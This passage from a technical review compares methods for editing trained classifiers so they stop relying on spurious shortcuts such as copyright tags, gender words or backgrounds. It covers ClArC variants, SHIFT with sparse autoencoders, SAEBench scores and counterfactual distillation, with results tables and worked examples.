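In the TCAV example, the derivative for the tag was 0.4 for one horse photograph and −0.2 for another. Squaring these derivatives gives penalties of 0.16 and 0.04, so training penalises the network for using the tag as evidence either for or against the class. A multiplier sets the strength of the penalty relative to the ordinary training error. The layers up to the edit again stay frozen.

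Dreyer and colleagues compared the three methods on four tasks. They added an artefact to one class in three of the datasets. The fourth, CelebA, already had few blond people wearing collars. The table gives a VGG-16 network's percentage accuracy, first on clean pictures and then on pictures with the artefact.

| Task | Shortcut | Unedited | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
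| Bone age from hand X-rays | Raised brightness | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Type of skin lesion | Message hidden in the pixel values | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ImageNet classes | Timestamp | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| Blond hair | Collar | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

Dreyer and colleagues repeated this with two other network designs. In all 12 combinations of network and task, RR-ClArC had or tied for the highest accuracy on pictures with the artefact. They tuned the strength of its penalty on validation data, which may explain part of its lead. With an EfficientNet-B0 network, however, RR-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84.2% to 78.7% for skin lesions and from 96.6% to 92.0% for blond hair. P-ClArC did much worse on the same network, with 19.7% accuracy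 on clean lesion pictures.

The comparison also included an older method that penalises gradients at marked pixels. It could not correct the bone-age network for brightness because the artefact covered the whole image, leaving no smaller region to mark, and accuracy on brightened X-rays stayed at 49.8%. A direction in the activations can represent brightness as easily as it represents a timestamp.

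The RR-ClArC penalty measures only how the score responds to small changes along the direction. If a strong tag has already pushed the score to its maximum, the derivative is zero, so the photograph has a penalty of zero even though its score depends on the tag. The penalty can still be nonzero for an untagged photograph, so the training data should include both tagged and untagged photographs.

RR-ClArC can also apply the penalty to a single class. In the ImageNet test, the timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", a kind of fish, but similar digits are valid evidence for "digital clock". P-ClArC and A-ClArC change the activations before the network computes class scores, so they affect every class. Both lowered accuracy on "digital clock" and other classes whose scores rose when a timestamp was present. RR-ClArC preserved accuracy on those classes when the penalty applied only to "tench".

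### Editing only the inputs that need it

Bareeva and colleagues propose Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), which limits the damage from P-ClArC by applying it only to inputs that meet a condition. The network first processes the input as usual. If the condition holds, the later layers run again on the projected activations; otherwise, the original prediction is used.

Bareeva and colleagues tested two conditions for deciding when R-ClArC should remove an artefact. The class condition holds when the network predicts a class associated with the artefact, such as "horse" for the copyright tag. The artefact condition holds when a linear detector finds the artefact in the activations. They also tried requiring both. If several artefacts are possible, R-ClArC removes only those whose condition holds.

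The next table gives percentage accuracy on the skin-lesion pictures. The first number in each cell is for clean pictures, and the second is for a test set in which the researchers added a reflection to every picture.

| Network | Unedited | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artefact condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 83.0 / 46.2 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
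| VGG16 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 | 83.5 / 59.8 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

R-ClArC prevented most of the damage to clean pictures. On pictures with reflections, the class condition raised accuracy above the unedited network's in all three cases, by 8 to 28 percentage points. The artefact condition helped less and slightly lowered ResNet18's accuracy. P-ClArC did best for VGG16 on these pictures, all of which needed correcting. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to R-ClArC's conditions sometimes failing to trigger the correction.

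A repair can preserve clean accuracy and still fail. In another test, with two kinds of bird, the researchers put a green box in a third of the training pictures of kind A and relabelled these pictures as kind B. Networks trained on this data usually classified any bird with a green box as B. With the artefact condition, ResNet18's accuracy on birds of kind A with a box rose from 12.1% to 97.0%, while its clean accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 97.6%. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, no version of R-ClArC improved accuracy on birds with a box. Bareeva and colleagues note that removing a single direction is not always enough.

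The class condition failed in a different way for ResNet18. The network's accuracy on clean birds fell to 40.1%, the same as with P-ClArC. Correct answers of "B" also met the condition, so clean birds of kind B went through the projection, which often changed the answer to "A".

### Which examples the methods need

All four methods need examples with and without the artefact to learn the direction, and these can come from a single class. In the collection of 1,000 photographs, the tagged and untagged horses would be enough, which helps because tagged cars are rare. Someone has to record which horse photographs have the tag, but they don't need to outline it. Delzer and Bender consider this need for labels an obstacle in practice.

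P-ClArC needs only the shortcut direction. R-ClArC also needs either a list of affected classes or an artefact detector, which can be trained with the same artefact labels. A-ClArC and RR-ClArC need labelled pictures from all classes for further training, but none of the car pictures has to contain the tag. Tagged car pictures are important for checking afterwards whether the repair worked, and they can be made by pasting the tag onto untagged ones.

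Using examples from one class has several weaknesses, including a shortage of untagged horses. Edited pictures can help with this shortage. Bareeva and colleagues improved their directions by adding the artefact to copies of clean pictures. For band-aids in EfficientNet-B0, the direction learned from existing pictures was useless, with a cosine similarity of −0.08 to the true change in activations. The direction learned with the edited copies had a similarity of 0.45.

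The examples with and without the artefact may also differ in other ways. Anders and colleagues found that every stole picture with rounded corners showed the same person wearing the same blue stole. When they applied P-ClArC at a late layer, the stole lost relevance and the corners gained it. No formula could have distinguished the artefact from the stole using these examples.

A direction learned in one class may also fail in another. Adience is a collection of face photographs in which shirt collars are common on men and rare on women. Anders and colleagues learned a collar direction from photographs of men and used it to correct a gender classifier. For men, the edit reduced the relevance of collars, but it also reduced the relevance of uncovered ears. For women, it sometimes had no effect on collars, and it responded to a pearl necklace and the outline of long hair as if they were collars.

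The clean average $z$ can cause a similar problem. In the example where $n$ is 2 for horses and −2 for cars, the average clean horse has activations (2, 2). Using this average as $z$ when removing the direction (1, 0) sets every picture's first activation to 2. A clean car then moves from (−2, −2) to (2, −2). If the classifier outputs "horse" whenever $2a_1 + a_2$ is positive, the car's score changes from −6 to 2, and it is misclassified as a horse. If $z$ were instead the average of clean pictures from both classes, weighted equally, the car's score would be −2 and the output would still be "car".

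This may help explain the damage in the green-box test. Bareeva and colleagues took their clean examples only from kind A, and the edited ResNet18 then classified many clean birds of kind B as A.

### Editing class scores and pruning unused features

SpuFix, a repair by Neuhaus and colleagues, doesn't require artefact labels for individual pictures. It builds on their search of ImageNet, in which they split each class score into the contributions of principal components and people marked the spurious ones. SpuFix subtracts a marked component's contribution from the class score. In the earlier example, where two components added 2.8 and 0.2 to a score, SpuFix would lower the score by 2.8 if the first were spurious.

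The edit affects only the class for which people marked the component. Removing the bird feeder's contribution to "hummingbird" therefore doesn't stop the network from using feeders as evidence for another class. The edit also leaves the activations unchanged, so it can't cause the kind of damage that P-ClArC causes across all classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested SpuFix on their collection of pictures that contain a spurious feature but not the object. For the robust ResNet-50 used in the search, SpuFix raised the average AUROC from 0.630 to 0.763. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test pictures fell by 0.6 percentage points, which they regard as partly a benefit because some of the lost correct answers had relied on spurious features. For example, cropping often removes the puck from test pictures in the "puck" class, so the classifier can identify the class only from the surroundings.

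SpuFix also improved the scores of other ImageNet networks and lowered their accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. But the test collection covers features found in the same search, so these results don't show how a repaired network would handle shortcuts that the search missed.

All these repairs require someone to identify the shortcut first. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2024) describes a method that does not. Once a person has approved how the model uses a set of clean data, the method prunes features that these data do not activate. Bareeva and colleagues list this method among those for editing trained models.

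Suppose someone downloads a horse classifier and has 200 horse photographs without copyright tags. If the heatmaps for these photographs look sensible, they can approve the features the classifier used. A feature that responds only to copyright tags would never be active on these photographs. Pruning it would leave their classifications unchanged and prevent tags from affecting later classifications, even if nobody had noticed a tag.

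The same rule can remove valid features. If none of the 200 photographs shows a foal, a feature that helps recognise foals could be inactive and get pruned. The approved photographs must also be free of the shortcut. If they all came from show-jumping events, features for hurdles would be active throughout and survive pruning.

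## Can a person switch off shortcut features without new data?

Sometimes a shortcut matches the label on every training example. If every horse photograph had a copyright tag and no car photograph did, nobody could learn a tag direction by comparing tagged horses with untagged ones. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proposes SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for such cases. A program lists the sparse autoencoder latents that most affect a classifier's output, a person marks those unrelated to the task, and the program sets them to zero.

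### Nurses and professors

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right by recognising gender, profession or both. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

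The researchers built classifiers on two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. They averaged one layer's activations over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a biography and trained a linear classifier on these averages. For Gemma, many layers worked equally well on the training task, so they used the test set to pick the layer where the classifier generalised worst. This left the most room for a repair to help.

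### Estimating the effect of each latent

The Gemma dictionaries have about 1.3 million latents across all layers, too many to switch off one at a time. SHIFT therefore estimates how much the classifier's error would rise if latent $j$, with strength $z_j$, were zero:

$$E_j = m(x \text{ with } z_j = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession. The simplest estimate is $-z_j \, \partial m / \partial z_j$, which is gradient times input with the sign reversed because $m$ measures error. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version, which averages the gradient at ten points between zero and the latent's actual strength, much as integrated gradients does:

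$$\hat E_j = -z_j \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{\alpha \in \{0,\, 0.1,\, \dots,\, 0.9\}} \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{\alpha z_j}$$

Suppose a classifier's answer depends on a single latent with strength 3, and each unit raises the log-odds of "nurse" by 2. The log-odds are then 6, a probability of 99.8%. Setting the latent to zero would lower the probability to 50% and raise the error by 0.69. The simple estimate of this increase is only 0.015, because the classifier is so confident that a small change in the latent hardly affects the error. The ten-point average gives 0.85, which is too high but still shows that the latent matters. In their networks, Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most latents but too low in some early parts of the network.

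They added up each latent's estimates over all tokens, averaged the totals over the training biographies, and kept the latents with the largest effects, which left 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. They then looked at the passages from a large general text collection that activated each latent most, and at the words it made more or less likely. One latent responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They marked 55 of the 67 Pythia latents and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents for removal.

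### Accuracy before and after

The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced test set. "Gender" is the share of answers that matched the person's gender, meaning "professor" for a man and "nurse" for a woman. It should be about 50 if the classifier ignores gender. "Worst" is the worst-group accuracy for profession.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Worst | Gender | Gemma: profession | Worst | Gender |
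|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9 | 24.4 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 | 81.9 |
| Random latents set to zero | 61.8 | 24.4 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 18.0 | 82.3 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 52.4 |
| Latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 80.8 | 56.7 | 53.7 |
| Units chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 41.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 5.6 | 84.3 |
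| Keyword similarities | 83.3 | 67.7 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 50.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 93.1 | 50.6 |

SHIFT nearly eliminated the link with gender in both models. Removing random latents had almost no effect, but this is a weak control, because most random latents are probably rarely active in these biographies. In a more demanding comparison, a program used the gender labels in the balanced set to find the latents that contributed most to predicting gender, and removed as many as the researchers had marked. The researchers had no labelled examples that separated gender from profession, yet their choices gave the same profession accuracy for Pythia and were 4.8 points worse for Gemma.

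The same procedure worked poorly with the network's own units. For Pythia, removing the units that contributed most to predicting gender helped less than SHIFT, and for Gemma it made the results worse. Marks and colleagues explain that these units are also useful for predicting profession. People could not have chosen the units by hand either. On a scale of 0 to 100, human raters gave the most influential units for this task an average interpretability score of 36.0, compared with 81.5 for the most influential latents.

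The keyword method also relies on human judgement. A person lists 20 relevant words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and a linear classifier receives only how similar the biography's activations are to those of each word. For Gemma, this was much more accurate than SHIFT without retraining. However, the keyword classifier was trained on its restricted inputs, so it is fairer to compare it with SHIFT after retraining, which did better for both models.

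### Training with the latents switched off

Marks and colleagues retrained only the linear classifier, using the same biased biographies, and kept the marked latents at zero throughout. Gender still predicted every training label, but the classifier could no longer easily use it. Retraining could have restored the bias if the ablation had left enough information about gender in the activations, but the results show that the bias did not return.

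Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) suppresses unwanted directions during training. As with the projection in P-ClArC, this could work because later layers can't use the gender direction to reduce their error if every example has the same value along it. But the suppression has to cover every direction that carries gender. If it covers pronouns but not first names, training on the biased biographies will still reward the use of names. If the layers before the edit are also being trained, they might learn to encode gender in a new direction.

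### What human judgement has to supply

Training examples of male nurses and female professors would have indicated that gender is not the target. SHIFT instead gets this information from a person who knows that "née" is irrelevant to someone's profession.

SHIFT doesn't need new labelled examples, but it does need broader unlabelled data to train a dictionary that separates gender from profession. Marks and colleagues trained Pythia's dictionaries on general text, which presumably mentions male nurses and female professors, so gender could get latents of its own. If they had used only the biased biographies, a single latent might have stood for "female nurse", and nobody could have removed the gender without also removing the profession.

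Marks and colleagues acknowledge that human labels may vary between people and between tasks. Their raters, who were machine learning researchers, tended to describe a latent's topic, such as politics, and overlook grammar, such as plural nouns. Someone could likewise label a latent "hospital staff" without noticing that it is active only near the word "she".

Some Gemma latents were active mainly on a marker at the start of each text and had no clear meaning. The researchers therefore neither inspected them nor switched them off, even though they could have large effects. SHIFT also leaves in place whatever part of the activations the dictionary fails to reproduce, including any information about gender in that part.

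Even a latent with a clear meaning can be hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. For example, a latent might respond to "women's health", a field in which nurses work, but the phrase might also appear more often in women's biographies. Removing the latent loses evidence about the profession, while keeping it may preserve some of the shortcut.

The biased biographies can't show whether the person judged correctly, so Marks and colleagues needed the balanced set to confirm that SHIFT had worked. Someone without such a set could still swap the pronouns and names in a few biographies and see whether the classifier's answers change.

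### Would deleting the gendered words have worked?

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this task is too easy to validate the method. Gender is visible in individual words such as "she" and "Mr", so a dictionary that only recognised words would have been enough. Removing only the 10 marked Pythia latents directly after the model's input layer gave 85.6% accuracy and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the results of removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

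The post also describes a repair that requires no dictionary. Its author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies, then trained a linear classifier on Pythia's activations. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group. This matches SHIFT with retraining, but the classifier used a different layer. At the layer Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%. Someone with only the biased data might not have been able to tell which layer would generalise better, so the best figures make the two methods look more clearly equal than they are.

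A reply published with the post accepts that word deletion can match SHIFT here, and says SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to deleting words. If so, SHIFT would fail wherever word deletion fails. The reply regards the results without the input-layer latents as very weak evidence that SHIFT works more generally. It also says SHIFT has one advantage, because inspecting latents can reveal a correlation nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing about the correlation first.

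If the shortcut in an image is a tag, cropping it out would be simpler than training a dictionary. SHIFT would be more useful for a colour cast or a background that is hard to edit, but the test on biographies doesn't show how well it handles such features. According to the post, later studies, including the one by Casademunt and colleagues, found promising results on more complex data, but their settings were also fairly artificial.

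The best way to choose latents may also depend on the shortcut. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested ablations in the larger model Gemma-2-9B, using tasks that associated demographic groups with names, professions and education levels. Ablating latents chosen by their effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the model's ability to recognise names. For bias about education, choosing latents by their correlation with the attribute worked better. A list ranked only by effect, as in SHIFT, might therefore miss some relevant latents.

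### The spurious correlation removal score

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for dictionaries trained on language models, turns the SHIFT experiment into a benchmark. Its spurious correlation removal score uses a classifier trained on data in which a target, such as profession, coincides with an unwanted attribute, such as gender. A program sets the latents identified with the unwanted attribute to zero, then measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that the usual version uses two datasets and removes 10 latents without retraining the classifier.

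One way to put such results on a common scale is to calculate how much of the gap between the biased classifier and one trained on balanced data the ablation closes:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after ablation} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy with balanced training} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

For SHIFT without retraining, this ratio is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia and (76.0 − 67.7) / (95.0 − 67.7) = 0.30 for Gemma. The Gemma result is low, even though the link with gender almost disappeared, because the ablation also removed information about the profession.

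*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a short period of extra training noticeably lowered some dictionaries' spurious correlation removal scores, while substantially improving their results on other *SAEBench* tests, including one of how well a few latents capture a concept. Anyone choosing a dictionary for this kind of repair should therefore check the spurious correlation removal score separately.

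*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) used the score to evaluate a training method that ties the direction each latent detects more closely to the direction it adds to the activations. For Pythia-160M, dictionaries trained this way scored higher than standard ones at every sparsity level tested. For Gemma-2-2B, standard training was slightly better when up to about 110 latents were active on average, and above that the new method was better by a growing margin. The Gemma result is evidence against the paper's suggestion that the method helps more when a dictionary has to be more selective, because a dictionary with more active latents is less selective.

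These scores measure the dictionary more than the whole repair process. The benchmark specifies the unwanted attribute in advance, so a high score doesn't show that a person would have noticed it or marked the right latents.

The score also requires a classifier that uses the shortcut, which can be a problem for tests on images. In Waterbirds, a common image benchmark, the background (land or water) usually matches the type of bird. A classifier built on a strong image model might largely ignore the background even after training on these pictures. Suppose it scores 94% on balanced data, compared with 95% for a classifier trained on balanced data. An ablation that happens to raise accuracy by half a point would then seem to close half the gap, although there was hardly any shortcut to remove. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues,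 2026) adapts several *SAEBench* measures beyond language models. Anyone adapting this score in this way should first check that the unedited classifier does much worse when the background and the bird don't match.

### Does an ablation carry over to another dictionary?

A person's marks apply to only one dictionary. Retraining it with a different random seed gives different latents, so someone might want to transfer the marks to the most similar latents in the new dictionary. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether this works for DINOv2 and for SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

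Li paired each latent in one dictionary with one in another, choosing the pairs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then removed each latent of a pair separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. If the first ablation changes the output by $\delta$ and the matched one by $\delta'$, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

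where the sums run over a set of images. Li counted an ablation as carrying over if the error was at most 0.25. For example, a matched ablation that changes the output in the same direction but by half as much has an error of exactly 0.25.

Ablations carried over for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None carried over when Li shuffled the matches or used a second dictionary with random directions. The matches are therefore far better than chance, but a person who relies on them would often remove something other than what they had marked.

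Similar directions aren't enough because two latents can add the same direction in different parts of an image. Li therefore also compared what the latents add to the activations at the layer where the ablation takes place. The error at that layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ measures how well the latents' strengths agree across the parts of the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If $c$ is 0.99 and $r$ is 1, the error is 0.12 when $\rho$ is 0.95 but 0.61 when $\rho$ is 0.7. Using the same limit of 0.25, this measure wrongly predicted whether the ablation would carry over for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting, compared with 3.4% for a rule based only on directions. Li added the layer measure after seeing the main results, but it also made fewer errors on a second sample of latents.

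Li did not test whether the ablations removed a shortcut from a classifier. If a latent has no match in the second dictionary, that dictionary may still be useful for removing the shortcut, because the latent's information may be split among several others, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for some features of language models. With a new dictionary, it is safer to inspect the influential latents again, remove all the shortcut-related ones together, and check the classifier's answers on edited examples.

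## Do the edits work, and what do they damage?

Most repairs make a classifier rely less on its shortcut, but by widely varying amounts, and some lower accuracy on pictures it used to get right. Researchers have developed these methods using different terms and, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, rarely compare them with similar ones. Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods on the same networks, with very little data.

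### Five repairs for the same networks

The repair experiments reused the five tasks from the SpRAy tests: bright squares, smiling faces, blond hair, cancer in tissue images (from the Camelyon17 dataset) and ovarian follicles. Apart from Follicles, which was left unchanged, each dataset had only 800 training images, with 8 in each rare group. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images. Every repair for a given dataset was applied to the same trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The network for the symmetric Squares data classified 97.5% of its validation images correctly by using the brightness of the background, but its average group accuracy on test images was 51.1%.

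Two of the repairs were P-ClArC, which removes the shortcut direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC, which penalises the network for responding to it. This version of P-ClArC, unlike the original, also retrained the layers after the edit.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equally many images from each group. With 8 images in the smallest group, that meant 32 images in total. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) retrains the whole network but aims to reduce the error of the worst group instead of the average error:

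$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_g$ for its average error on group $g$. In practice, the method counts groups with high errors more heavily.

The fifth repair, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new training images. Suppose a classifier relies on the copyright tag to recognise horses. An image generator changes a photograph of a tagged horse just enough for the classifier to label it "car". A teacher, such as a human expert, then checks what changed. If the generator only erased the tag, the picture still shows a horse, so CFKD adds it to the training data with the label "horse". If the generator turned the horse into a car, the classifier was using a valid feature, and CFKD discards the picture. The classifier then trains on the enlarged dataset, which contains more untagged horses.

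CFKD doesn't need anyone to label the shortcut, and it can work even if the original data has no untagged horses. The other four methods need group labels. The table shows average group accuracy in percent when those four had the true labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 52.1 | 61.3 |
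| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 79.2 |

CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets in the full comparison. P-ClArC improved every network, though often by less than CFKD did. Each dataset had only one trained network, so differences of a point or two mean little.

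The test put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender took the 32 images from the original training data so that every method had the same material. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 correctly, so DFR had almost no errors to learn from. Delzer and Bender also suggest that retraining only the last layer may be too limited for simple shortcuts such as background brightness. But the lack of new images better explains DFR's result on symmetric Squares, because CFKD also retrained only the last layer and reached 94.5% there.

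### Gains in one group, losses in another

Average accuracy can stay the same while some groups get worse. On asymmetric Camelyon17, RR-ClArC left the average almost unchanged but raised the worst group's accuracy from 42.1% to 54.9%, so the other three groups must have lost about 14 percentage points between them. CFKD also left the average unchanged on this dataset, but the worst group's accuracy fell to 36.2%. The generated tissue images looked plausible, and Delzer and Bender could not work out what had gone wrong.

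Such losses are visible in the Squares data because two brightness values largely define each picture, so the researchers could plot a network's answer for every combination. On the symmetric version, Group DRO corrected about half of the rare-group pictures but made the network less confident, and sometimes wrong, on pictures from the common groups. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC corrected many rare-group pictures without this loss.

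### How much the winning method was helped

Bender helped devise CFKD, and both researchers worked on a paper that developed it further, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025). That paper already contained most of the table's figures for the symmetric datasets and Follicles, so the later study is not independent confirmation. The results for DFR, a rival method, also differ on Follicles, with 73.3% in the earlier paper and 82.7% in the later one.

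CFKD's teacher was an oracle model rather than a human expert. The oracle was a second network trained on data in which all groups were the same size, and someone who had such data could use that network directly. A human teacher would have had to make 4,000 judgments, because the researchers generated four pictures for each of the 1,000 training and validation images. Labelling the shortcut in 1,000 images by hand would require a quarter as many, although the person would need to know what the shortcut was.

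Some evidence suggests that a person can act as the teacher. On a version of Squares with a weaker shortcut, Bender and colleagues found that a human teacher improved the network, though less than the oracle did. When the teacher answered at random, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement came from the teacher's judgments and not just from the extra pictures.

The choice of image generator also affects the results. Replacing the researchers' generator with each of three others lowered average group accuracy on symmetric Squares from 94.5% to 51.1%, 51.1% and 88.1%. On symmetric Camelyon17, none of the three gave better results than the uncorrected network.

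### When SpRAy supplies the labels

In practice, shortcut labels may not be available. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which were accurate for Squares but much less accurate for the other datasets. For four of the nine datasets, the labels were too poor to use. The next table gives average group accuracy, first with the true labels and then with SpRAy's.

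| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
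| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Most results got worse. On Follicles, RR-ClArC fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. P-ClArC reached 78.3% with the same labels, which suggests that the labels were not the only problem.

The symmetric Squares result supports the same conclusion. SpRAy mislabelled only about 3 of the 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC scored seven points higher with these labels than with the true ones. Better labels can't explain that difference, and the more likely cause is how the researchers had to choose among many versions of each repair.

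### Choosing a repair with two pictures

Each ClArC method has settings, such as which layer to edit and how to compute the direction. RR-ClArC also needs a penalty strength, which Delzer and Bender varied from 0.1 to 10 million. They tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images.

Outside Follicles, each rare group has only two validation images, so one image changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 percentage points. Suppose a search tries 200 combinations, and each produces a classifier that is right half the time on rare-group images. The chance of getting all four rare-group validation images right is 1 in 16, so about 12 of these classifiers would look perfect on the rare groups. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would miss at least one of the four in about a third of cases, and the search might discard it.

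This happened in the experiments. On the asymmetric Blond data, P-ClArC did best on the test images when it edited the sixth layer, but best on the validation images when it edited the first. On the smiling faces with SpRAy's labels, one of the 20 versions of RR-ClArC that scored best on the validation images would have done about as well as the version chosen with true labels. It ranked only twelfth on the validation images, some of which had wrong labels.

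Follicles had more validation images, but the choice was still unreliable. With true labels, the search chose a P-ClArC version that used a linear classifier's weights as the shortcut direction and scored 76.6%. With all other settings the same, the pattern direction would have scored 81.1%. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's validation scores had no meaningful relationship to its test scores.

DFR and Group DRO have fewer settings, so a search over them is less likely to pick a version that scores well by chance. Instead of group accuracy, CFKD uses feedback accuracy, the share of generated pictures in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If a classifier still relies on the tag, the generator can change the classifier's answer by erasing the tag. The teacher then disagrees that the class has changed, and the score stays low. This measure needs no group labels, but it depends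 on the teacher and the generator.

### Removing one shortcut when there are several

Each of these datasets had one intended shortcut, but real data may contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that many vision models, including large foundation models, perform poorly when several shortcuts are present at once, and that methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

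*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* presents two benchmarks. In the first, UrbanCars, a classifier must identify a car's body type, and the background and a second object in the picture both serve as shortcuts. The training set has 4,000 images per class, with separate labels for the car, the background and the object, so researchers can measure accuracy when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are. The second, ImageNet-W, tests whether models rely on a watermark. Nearly every modern vision model the researchers examined did.

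Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation based on a simple classifier that adds up its evidence. Its score for the correct class is

$$M = s_c + \sum_{j \text{ agrees}} s_j - \sum_{j \text{ misleads}} s_j$$

where $s_c$ is the strength of the valid feature and $s_j$ the strength of each shortcut not yet removed. The answer is correct if $M$ is positive.

Suppose the shape of a horse adds 2 to a classifier's "horse" score, a meadow adds 3 and a tag adds 1.5. A street instead of a meadow subtracts 3, and a missing tag subtracts 1.5. The table gives the score for four kinds of horse photograph.

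| Photograph | No repair | Tag removed as a cue | Background removed as a cue | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, meadow | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Tag, street | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| No tag, meadow | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| No tag, street | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Before the repair, the classifier recognised a tagged horse in a street because the tag helped outweigh the street. Once the classifier ignores the tag, it gets this picture wrong because the background now decides the answer, even though the classifier relies on the background no more than before. The worst group's score still improves, from −2.5 to −1. If the classifier ignored only the background instead, it would get all four groups right, because the shape (2) outweighs the tag (1.5).

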